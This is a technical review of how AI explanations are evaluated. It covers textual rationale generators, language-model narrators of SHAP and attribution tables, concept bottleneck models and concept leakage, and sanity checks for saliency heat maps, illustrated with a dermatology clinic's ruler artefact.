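In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) tried to connect explanations more directly to the model. They distinguished rationalisations, which justify a car's behaviour afterwards, from "introspective" explanations, which are based on the internal state of the car's controller, the network that sets its speed and direction. The controller has an attention map, a set of weights that determines how much each region of the camera image contributes to its calculations.

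They built the connection in two ways. Under strong alignment, the text generator uses the image features weighted by the controller's attention. Under weak alignment, the generator has its own attention map, and a loss term penalises differences from the controller's map. For comparison, they also trained a rationalising version without that term. In one clip, the controller attended to a vehicle ahead. The introspective versions output that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalising version didn't mention the vehicle and output that the car was turning right.

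So the explanation is partly tied to the controller, but the tie is limited in three ways. High attention shows only that a region could have influenced the driving. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier filtering method that removed about 60% of the highlighted pixels, but they left such filtering for future work. The tie also covers only where the controller attends, not how it processes what is there. Finally, the wording comes from human annotators, who watched the videos, imagined themselves as driving instructors and wrote down why the driver had acted. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are themselves rationalisations.

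Human judges rated 66.0% of the weakly aligned explanations correct, 64.0% of the rationalisations and 62.4% of the strongly aligned explanations, which had the closest connection to the controller. With 250 clips, each version was four or five clips behind the one above it. The ratings measure how well a sentence fits the video, so they couldn't have shown whether a closer connection to the controller made the explanations more faithful.

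Strong alignment wouldn't fix the clinic's generator either. The generator would receive features from the part of the photograph containing the ruler, but it could still describe them only in dermatologists' phrases.

### Language models that narrate another model's output

Developers no longer need to train a generator because they can give a general-purpose language model the prediction and ask it for the reasons. *DermoGPT* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind, with a skin image, the confirmed diagnosis and a list of possible clinical concepts. The model is told to write a step-by-step rationale as an expert would explain it to a colleague. The prompt's worked example lists asymmetry and an irregular border for a melanoma. A model trained on the resulting texts would learn from reasons that another model wrote to fit a diagnosis it had been given.

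*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model that writes a plausible explanation after the decision should be credited with generating a rationale, but not with explaining the decision. It argues that such rationales can still help people form hypotheses or summarise a pattern.

The narrator has more information to use if it also receives feature attributions, which estimate how much each input raised or lowered the score. The usual method for tables of data is SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), the prompt for a refused loan contains the applicant's details, the averages for accepted applicants, the predicted risk, the three features with the largest SHAP values, and instructions on content and style. The narrator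 can then write, for example, that the loan's 48-month term counted most against the applicant and that the average term for accepted applicants was about 18 months.

An explanation written after the decision can contain real information about the model. But the language model that writes it also draws on general knowledge of loans, and Van den Bulck and colleagues found that language models made plausible but false statements when applicants had certain feature values.

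A developer can check the narrative against the SHAP table. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts the rank and value that a narrative gives each feature and reports any mismatches with the table. If there are none, it labels the narrative "100% faithful to the SHAP table". That label is accurate if read literally, but the table is itself a post hoc estimate of what the model did, so even a perfect narrative can be no more faithful to the model than the table is.

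*NEURON* (2026) reports that narratives scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.558 for raw SHAP output. The narratives also covered 94.2% of the SHAP weight, but a factor counts as covered if the narrative mentions it, even if the narrative gets its direction wrong.

For the clinic's photograph, the explanation depends on which features the table includes. A competent narrator will report the ruler if the table has a row for it and attributes most of the 0.91 to it. But if engineers built the table from the ABCD features alone, the ruler has no row, and even a narrator that copies the table perfectly will write about borders.

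### Checking a narrator claim by claim

The most detailed test of such narration is *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026). The model behind the reports predicts whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Many patients lack some of the tests it can use, so Kamalov took 307 people with complete data and hid every combination of MRI, amyloid PET (a brain scan), spinal fluid and genotype results. Restoring a hidden result and rerunning the model showed how that result would have changed the prediction.

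For 40 of these people, four language models wrote reports for a memory-clinic physician from the prediction and its attributions. Three were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger proprietary model. Each model wrote a report on each person for every combination of 16 sets of available tests, five ways of handling missing data and four sets of instructions, which made 51,200 reports in all. Software split the reports into claims and checked each against the attributions or a rerun of the prediction model.

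| Instructions | Narrator | Missing tests acknowledged | Claims about a feature's direction correct | Claims about the value of a missing test correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions and a list of available tests | Open-weight | 47.9% | 86.6% | 38.7% |
| | Sonnet 5.5 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 16.8% |
| Missing tests named as well | Open-weight | 88.1% | 88.2% | 26.8% |
| | Sonnet 5.5 | 88.2% | 99.9% | 6.3% |
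| Fixed template | Open-weight | 84.8% | 86.1% | 40.5% |
| | Sonnet 5.5 | 94.5% | 100% | 81.5% |
| Template, with failed claims sent back for revision | Open-weight | 83.6% | 88.0% | 69.4% |
| | Sonnet 5.5 | 95.2% | 100% | 99.9% |

The last column covers statements such as "a PET scan would be unlikely to change this assessment", which might lead a physician to order or skip a test. Nothing in the narrators' input could support these claims, so they were guesses. The open-weight models mostly wrote that the missing test would change the prediction, while Sonnet mostly wrote that it wouldn't. The claims became reliably accurate only when Sonnet wrote them and the system checked each one against a rerun of the model. Kamalov concludes that developers should generate these statements from reruns or leave them out.

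To make a correct claim about direction, such as "poor memory scores raised the risk", a model only has to copy correctly from the table. Sonnet got two of 4,228 such claims wrong, so this task is close to solved for a strong current model. With the template, the open-weight models got 73.8%, 88.0% and 92.0% right, in order of size.

Kamalov nearly missed the open-weight models' errors because the original rule-based checker failed to recognise most of the claims. It found no direction errors in a sample of 50 reports. Another language model then annotated the same 50, and a physician confirmed every annotation. Twenty-seven reports contained at least one claim that contradicted the attributions or misstated a fact about the patient, such as their sex. In a larger sample, the checker picked out 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a language-model judge counted 8,615 about direction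 alone. Sending failed claims back had made direction claims almost perfect according to the checker, but had made no clear difference according to the judge. A supplier who reports a low error rate should therefore also report how many claims the checker examined.

The figures in the table come from the judge, and they also have limits. Kamalov calibrated the judge on only 24 reports. The annotations for those reports came from one of the two models that did the judging, and the two human annotators in the original plan never did theirs.

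The attribution tables given to the narrators were also flawed. On average, 12% to 23% of the attribution went to tests that the model had not received, and this rose to 28% to 45% when all four tests were missing. Some of this may be legitimate, since the absence of a test can be informative, but Kamalov couldn't separate the legitimate attribution from the faulty. A narrator that copies such a table faithfully may therefore tell a physician that a scan influenced the prediction when no scan was performed.

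### Signs that the text is not about the model

Some failures are visible in the text, or appear when someone changes what the writer receives:

- A wrong label gets an equally fluent reason. When Hendricks and colleagues supplied the label "painted bunting" with a photograph of a cliff swallow, their generator wrote of a red belly and a blue head. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that language models acting as judges of summaries often rationalised after researchers altered the labels, though it tested only summarisation and gave no confidence intervals.
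- The text cites a feature that isn't in the image. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), the medical model MedGemma mistook sarcoidosis for basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and justified this with a "pearly or waxy" lesion that the image didn't show.
- The description of an unchanged feature changes with the label, like the mole's border once the ruler is gone.
- The text stays the same after engineers replace the classifier with one that works differently.
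- The text would suit almost any case. The generator that scored best on Kayser and colleagues' measure of correct clinical evidence got the lowest rating from the clinician. It tended to mention lung opacity, which most of the radiologists' explanations also mention.
- The text contains a claim that nothing in the writer's input could support, such as a prediction of what a missing test would change.

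Readers may catch some wrong answers from the explanation alone. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) found that language models' explanations of wrong answers mentioned more evidence against the answer than their explanations of right ones. But the paper used separate, transparent classifiers to determine which evidence counted for or against an answer, so the pattern helps readers judge whether an answer is right, not how the model reached it.

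Developers can also filter out invented features. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) describes a critic, a second model that checks whether each phrase in an explanation matches something in the image. The critic would have caught the cliff swallow's red belly. But it would also accept "irregular border" for the clinic's photograph if the mole's border is irregular, regardless of what the classifier relied on.

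## Making a model decide through experts' concepts

A concept model first scores features that experts have named, then computes its answer from those scores, so no separate program is needed to explain the answer. This is the most serious attempt to make an explanation both plausible and faithful, but it guarantees faithfulness only for the second step.

### Two functions in sequence

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its usual form. One function, g, turns the input x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and another, f, turns those scores into the answer ŷ:

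ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

"Concept Bottleneck Models" resizes one layer of an ordinary neural network to have one unit per concept, and trains each unit to match the experts' labels. The paper tests this on knee X-rays, where the model uses ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to grade osteoarthritis, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

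Training uses two losses. L_C measures how far the scores are from the experts' labels c, and L_Y measures how far the answer is from the correct answer y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- Independent training fits g to the experts' labels and separately fits f to predict the answer from those same labels. The function f receives g's imperfect scores only once the model is in use.
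- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c) over the training examples. A larger λ gives more weight to getting the concepts right.

A clinician can correct a concept while using the model. If the model reports a bone spur and the radiologist sees that the bright spot is an artefact, she changes that score and the model recomputes the grade from the corrected scores. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. No radiologist made these corrections, and Koh and colleagues wanted human studies before drawing conclusions about teamwork.

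### What the design guarantees

The photograph can affect the answer only through the concept scores. If a model of this kind gives the clinic's mole 0.8 for asymmetry and 0.7 for border irregularity, and then 0.91 for melanoma, those scores produced the 0.91. Anyone can change one of them and see how the answer changes. If f is a weighted sum, its weights also show how much each concept counts.

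No such guarantee covers how g computed the 0.7. As an ordinary neural network, g can use anything in the photograph that correlates with the label "irregular border", including the ruler often placed beside a worrying mole. An engineer can test for this by painting out the ruler and checking whether the border score falls.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made heat maps for individual concepts in the bird model. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. They suspected that existing heat-map methods might not suit concept models, so the maps are weak evidence.

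Koh and colleagues found similar evidence when they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The concept models misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for a standard network, so using concepts reduced reliance on the background. But about 7% of the concept predictions were wrong, compared with about 3% on the original photographs, probably because the concept detectors had also learned to rely partly on the backgrounds.

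### A melanoma classifier built on dermatologists' features

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to skin lesions. They listed ten features of melanoma, such as grey patterns and black dots at the edge of the lesion, and eight of a nevus (an ordinary mole), such as having only one pattern and one colour. Fourteen dermatologists then annotated 3,611 images of 1,981 biopsied lesions by choosing features from the list and outlining where they saw them.

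The annotators knew each diagnosis and had to explain it. This avoided losing images to misdiagnosis, but it means that the labels justify a known answer. A dermatologist who knows that a lesion is a melanoma may find grey patterns that she would otherwise overlook.

The classifier uses ResNet50, a standard image network, to predict the features. It then applies a fixed rule, diagnosing melanoma if it has detected at least two melanoma features. Chanda and colleagues chose this threshold because it gave the best balance between missed melanomas and false alarms, and they note that it is similar to the seven-point checklist. A reader with the full list of detected features could check this second step by counting them.

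Training minimises

L = L_C + 10 · L_A

L_C is the loss for predicting the features, and L_A penalises the network when its heat maps for those features differ from the dermatologists' outlines. For each feature, Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, produces a map A of where the network finds it, and the outlines give a map H. The Dice score, 2AH / (A + H), measures the overlap between the two maps, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. L_A is one minus the average Dice score.

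For each diagnosis, the reader sees the name of a feature, the phrase "strong evidence" or "some evidence", and a polygon around the most influential region. Dermatologists who advised on the design rejected the usual rainbow-coloured overlay because it hid the lesion. The display includes every feature detected with a confidence above 0.7, or only the most likely one if none reaches that level. If a melanoma diagnosis depended on two less certain features, the display would show only one of them, so the explanation can be incomplete even for the step that is faithful to the model.

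The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, was 81%, compared with 80% for the same network trained without the annotations. To compare explanations, Chanda and colleagues had clinicians diagnose lesions without AI, choose features from the list and mark the regions. The average Dice score was 0.27 between a clinician's features and the system's, and 0.28 between two clinicians' features. Agreement was low in both cases, and the system agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The system's regions had an overlap of 0.48 with the clinicians', compared with 0.39 for the ordinary classifier's.

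These figures measure plausibility. To test faithfulness, Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels the heat map marked as important and measured how much the output changed. They concluded that the explanations remained faithful. The test can show that the network used something in a region, but not that it used the grey pattern named in the text.

They also found that the average heat-map value was 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary classifier. They took this as evidence that their system relied less on artefacts such as rulers. That may be true, but the system was trained to keep its maps within the outlines, so the maps aren't an independent check. Adding a ruler to an image and measuring the change in each feature score would be a more direct test.

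### How dermatologists used the explanations

In the 2024 reader study, 116 clinicians diagnosed the same lesions three times, at least two weeks apart: without AI, with the system's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis plus its explanation. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the diagnosis, and 73.2% with the explanation added. The last increase was not statistically significant.

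The explanations increased the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system's diagnoses by 18%. On the ten-point scales, average confidence rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8, and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0. The percentages are presumably larger than these averages imply because they average the relative change in each case, so a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100%.

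Greater trust in the system is useful only when its answers are correct. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them. The uncertainty interval for that difference runs from a 1.2-point decrease to a 10.9-point increase, so it is unclear whether the explanations led clinicians to follow more errors.

For melanomas, but not for nevi, clinicians trusted the system somewhat more when its features matched the ones they had chosen themselves. One annotator had labelled most nevi "melanoma simulator", and this became the system's most common explanation for a nevus, although many of the clinicians disagreed with it. A concept model can thus present one expert's labelling habit as if the whole profession shared it.

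Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a gain in accuracy. They tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists, who each diagnosed 16 images with the AI's diagnosis alone and later with explanations as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or by a little under half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. The rise was significant among the 51 tracked by webcam, but not among the 25 who wore a dedicated eye tracker, whose accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%.

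Everyone saw the images with explanations second, so practice may have contributed. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter much, citing research that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. With explanations displayed, the dermatologists' eyes stopped at an average of 22.7 points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI, compared with 16.7 when they agreed. The pattern was similar without explanations. Eye tracking can't show whether they were checking the AI's stated reason or looking for their own.

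The classifier had also changed. The 2024 version could learn only from annotated images, which limited its accuracy on new ones. Chanda and colleagues therefore gave the network two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the features, and trained the diagnosis on unannotated images as well. The diagnosis no longer comes from counting features, so the explanations are less closely connected to the decision than in the earlier study, even though the newer study had the better result for readers. Koh and colleagues had excluded designs like this from their correction experiments because changing a concept does not change the answer.

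### How a score can carry more than its name

Even when the answer does come from the concept scores, a score can contain information that its name doesn't describe. Researchers call this concept leakage. Suppose the clinic's engineers train a concept model jointly, with a small λ, and the screen displays any border score above 0.5 as "present":

| Photograph | Border score | Display | Melanoma score |
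|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border, no ruler | 0.51 | Irregular border: present | 0.30 |
| Irregular border, ruler | 0.59 | Irregular border: present | 0.91 |

In this invented case, g has learned to add 0.08 when there is a ruler, and f has learned to respond steeply to that difference. The concept is correct both times, so checking concept accuracy would not reveal the problem. The score of 0.59 is a faithful report of what f received, but the label "irregular border" doesn't show that the ruler caused the higher melanoma score. If the dermatologist confirms the border by setting the score to 1, she erases the information about the ruler and gives f a value unlike those it learned from, so the melanoma score could rise or fall.

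Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in the knee model by training versions with a single concept. Predictors given the concept's true value had typical errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which estimated the concept from the X-ray, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Their single score must therefore have contained information beyond the concept. Independently trained models did about as well as the true values allowed, so Margeloiu and colleagues favoured independent training.

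In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used handwritten digits to show that leakage doesn't require joint training. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore always false, and a predictor using their true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy. They trained g without reference to the task, then trained f on its scores, and the model reached 69%. The score for "is a 4" reflects how close an image is to counting as a 4, so a 9 and a 0, for example, get different scores even when both are far below 0.5. f learned to use those differences.

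In another test, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two scored 0.875 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The jointly trained concept model scored 0.999, because its scores for the two concepts also carried information about the third condition. One of the named concepts also looked more important than it was, so the model's apparent reasoning was wrong.

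### Measuring and reducing leakage

One simple measure, from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, or zero if that is negative. In the digit experiment, this gives 69 − 50 = 19 points. The measure requires knowing the best achievable accuracy, which is rarely available outside artificial tasks.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two other measures. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept contains about the answer than its true value does. Interconcept leakage is how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than their true values do. With one training run per design, the standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for concept-task leakage and 0.012 for interconcept leakage. A design called ECBM scored 0.002 and 0.000, but only because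 it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A leakage score near zero therefore counts in a design's favor only if the supplier also shows that the concepts determine the answer.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses such "hard" concept models. In the clinic's example, 0.51 and 0.59 would both become 1, which would remove the hidden signal. But a ruler in the image could still lead g to score a borderline case above the threshold. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a good deal of information about an image.

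Another approach adds unnamed scores to hold whatever the named ones leave out. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) traces this idea to the theory that leakage occurs because the list of concepts is too short. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried it, the extra score didn't reliably capture the missing concept, and the named scores still leaked. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts can influence one another and the answer, and reports that this reduces leakage.

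For most builders, independent training is the sensible starting point. Since f learns only from the experts' labels, it cannot learn a code hidden in g's scores. Independent training does not, however, prevent concept detectors from responding to the wrong thing.

### What the concepts cost

How much accuracy a concept model loses depends on how well the concepts cover the task. In the knee experiment, the concept models lost none. Their typical errors were 0.418 to 0.435, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts left out little that the models needed. On birds, the standard network misidentified 17.5%, the joint concept model 19.9% and the independent one 24.0%. The independent model, which is the least open to leakage, was among the least accurate.

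Annotation is expensive because experts have to label features as well as diagnoses. Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, point out that experts have to annotate hundreds of images and that success depends on the quality of their labels. Needing less training data may offset some of this expense. On knee images, a concept model matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the training data. Koh and colleagues also suggest that adding a few labels may take little extra work when a doctor has to look at the image anyway.

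### When the best predictor has no name

Chanda and colleagues accept that guiding a system towards human-like explanations may prevent it from recognising patterns that people don't see, but they think explanations doctors can verify are worth this loss. It helps if the system ignores the ruler, but it could miss cancers if it also ignores a real sign of melanoma that dermatologists haven't yet described.

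*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and that some leakage is therefore necessary. An independently trained model with only 22 bird concepts identified 47.6% of species correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed scores reached 73.3%. To keep corrections useful, the second model's training also penalized errors in the answers it gave when every named concept was replaced by its true value. The named concepts also kept their importance, since an average of 4.3 of the five scores with the largest weights for a species were the same in both models.

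Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model, which can't fully explain the species either. That is reasonable if the goal is to identify birds. But the less accurate model's second function used only the 22 scores, while the other model gets much of its accuracy from information outside the named concepts. Many small weights can add up, and at the clinic one of them could be on the ruler. Anyone presenting an explanation from such a model should state that it is partial and how much of the model's accuracy depends on the unnamed information.

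Corrections are also less safe than that result suggests. A busy clinician will fix only one or two concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, corrected bird concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, using models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss. In 91.2% of the sequences, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections, even though correcting every concept helped. The rises were small, and more common when the list of concepts left out more of what mattered. A further training penalty, applied whenever one more correct value made the answer worse, cut the share to 51.4% and the average size of the largest rise by 93%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Anyone buying a concept model because it can be corrected should ask for results after one or two corrections as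 well as after all of them.

If a model does much better with graded concept scores than with rounded ones, Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating the difference as a sign that the concepts need revising, with experts' help. At the clinic, engineers who traced the difference to the ruler could add "ruler present" to the list of concepts and label it in the training photographs. Explanations could then include the ruler, although no dermatologist would have put it on a checklist for melanoma.

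## Testing whether a heat map reflects the model

Most imaging classifiers contain no named concepts, so their builders usually explain them with heat maps. A coloured patch over a mole is easy to believe. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review that Jin and colleagues cite, found that one in three papers evaluated explanations using only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable.

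A heat map can look reasonable because it covers the region an expert would mark. Checking whether it covers the region the model used requires different tests. Knowing roughly what the colours represent makes both kinds of test easier to judge.

### Computing a heat map

The simplest heat map uses gradients. If S is the classifier's score and x_i is the brightness of pixel i, the map's value at that pixel is

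M_i = |∂S / ∂x_i|

This is how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and the others stay the same. Some versions keep the sign to distinguish pixels that raise the score from those that lower it.

A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which can differ from how much a region contributed. Suppose the ruler has already pushed the network's response to its maximum. Slightly brightening or darkening the ruler then has no effect, so it stays dark on the map, although painting it out would cut the score from 0.91 to 0.30. Integrated gradients addresses this by fading the photograph in from a blank image and averaging each pixel's gradients across the steps. It then multiplies each average by the pixel's difference from the blank image.

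Medical researchers more often use Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter in the last such layer produces a grid of numbers, A_k, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first gives each grid a weight, by averaging the gradient of the score over the grid's Z cells:

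α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_i Σ_j ∂S / ∂A_k(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j))

In an invented example with two filters, one responds to straight edges and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to smooth skin and has a weight of −0.3. In a cell over the ruler, their values are 2 and 1, so the map shows 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. In a cell over clear skin, their values are 0 and 2, so the total is −0.6, which the map shows as zero. Regions that lowered the score therefore don't appear on the map.

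The grid is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 × 14 cells, which software stretches over the whole image. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a square about 143 pixels across.

### Comparing a map with an expert's outline

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). Software turns the map into a shape by keeping the pixels above some threshold, then divides the area shared by the shape and the expert's outline by the total area they cover. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The Pointing Game is more lenient because it checks only whether the map's highest point falls inside the outline.

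*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten kinds of finding on a test set of chest X-rays, and a separate group outlined the same findings to show how well experts agree. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average about a quarter lower than the second group's. The gap was widest for lung lesions, which tend to be small. For two kinds of finding, however, Grad-CAM matched the reference better than the second group did.

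In their strangest result, the classifier detected support devices almost perfectly, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the highest point of the heat map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time, compared with over 90% for the radiologists. The classifier may have relied on something else in the picture, or it may have used the device and the map's grid was too coarse to follow a thin, winding shape.

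A low overlap score can't show whether the model or the map is at fault, because either can lower it. Saporta and colleagues call a good model with a bad map the nightmare case, since a hospital might reject a sound model because of a faulty map. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, add that a map can look right even when both the model and the mapping method are flawed, which could lead a hospital to trust a model it should reject.

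The best evidence that high overlap doesn't establish faithfulness comes from Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They tested eight methods on classifiers for pneumonia and pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung. As a baseline, they averaged the annotated regions from earlier patients into one blurred shape and used it for every patient. This shape contains no information about the classifier or the individual patient.

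| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The same average shape for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the condition | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a map marks more of the annotated pixels and fewer others. Only XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions instead of single pixels, scored higher than the average shape on either condition. A lung condition usually appears within the lungs, so a map can score fairly well by covering that area.

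The annotated regions also leave out things a classifier might use. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A classifier could learn to recognise the tube, and a faithful heat map would then score badly if much of the tube lay outside the annotated region.

A clinic that only wants a marker showing where the abnormality is should use a network trained to locate abnormalities, as Arun and colleagues recommend. However, that network's marker is a separate judgment about the patient and does not explain the classifier's score.

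### Training the map to match

Some developers build agreement with experts into training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed an early version in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). An expert marks the pixels that should not matter, and training adds a penalty for sensitivity to them. In simplified form, the penalty is

λ · Σ_i (m_i · ∂S / ∂x_i)²

where m_i is 1 for a pixel the expert has ruled out and 0 for any other, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The melanoma system by Chanda and colleagues did something similar with Grad-CAM maps and dermatologists' outlines.

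Such training can change what the classifier relies on, or only the heat map. The gradient penalty acts on the classifier itself by making the score less sensitive to small changes in the ruler. But the gradient is also near zero once the response to the ruler has reached its maximum, so a network could keep the penalty low and still raise its score from 0.30 to 0.91 whenever a ruler appears.

Penalties on Grad-CAM maps make it easier for a model to keep using a feature that the map no longer highlights. Each cell in the last convolutional layer draws on an area of the photograph much larger than the cell, so the cell over the mole can hold information about a ruler beside it. Training might move the ruler's influence into that cell, so that the map highlights the mole while the ruler affects the prediction as much as before.

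The clinic's engineers can check whether the extra training changed the model's decision or only its heat map by painting out the ruler before and after that training. Before the training, painting out the ruler lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.30. If the score afterwards falls only from 0.88 to 0.85, the training has changed the decision. If it still falls to about 0.30 while the map now highlights the mole, the training has only hidden the fault and left the clinic worse off. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who consider it unethical to optimise an explanation towards hiding undesirable attributes, and a developer could do that here without meaning to.

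Recordings of where radiologists look can replace hand-drawn outlines. Lago and colleagues point out that eye-tracking captures both the lesion and the surrounding tissue that radiologists consult. Gaze is therefore a richer target than an outline, but a less certain one, because people also look hard at things they go on to dismiss. The ruler test is still needed, since a network can learn to produce gaze-like maps as well as outline-like ones.

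### Scrambling the weights or the labels

A faithful heat map should depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests of this.

For the weight test, they computed a map from a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the output back to the input, recomputing the map at each stage. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned. If the clinic's map still highlights the ruler after all the weights have been randomized, the highlight is no evidence that the trained classifier used the ruler.

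For the label test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. They argue that if a map stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

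Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model. Eye specialists had rated this method highly in a study that Arun and colleagues cite.

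Integrated gradients gave a less clear result. With much of the network scrambled, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original. The method multiplies the gradients by the image, so the outline survives whatever the gradients are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out that multiplication and found that the maps did respond to scrambling. Part of the failure therefore came from the multiplication, which a reader could not have known from looking at the map.

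Arun and colleagues, with Adebayo among them, repeated the weight test on their chest X-ray classifiers. The table sets their results beside the original ones:

| Method | Everyday photographs and digits | X-rays, pneumothorax | X-rays, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
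| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

XRAI matched the annotated regions best but failed on both conditions. A buyer who chose a method by its overlap with those regions would have picked XRAI, even though its maps changed too little when the classifier lost everything it had learned.

Guided backpropagation went the other way, from failing to passing, possibly because of the pass mark. Arun and colleagues passed a method if scrambling the model changed its maps more than switching to a different patient did. Chest X-rays all show much the same anatomy, so maps for different patients may be fairly similar, and a modest change would be enough to pass. The similarity measure also matters. On one measure that Adebayo and colleagues used, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar after scrambling as guided backpropagation's did. Asking a supplier for results on the actual product, with the pass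 mark stated, makes more sense than relying on a method's general reputation.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. The test is far from sufficient, because a program that coloured pixels at random, using the weights to seed its random numbers, would pass.

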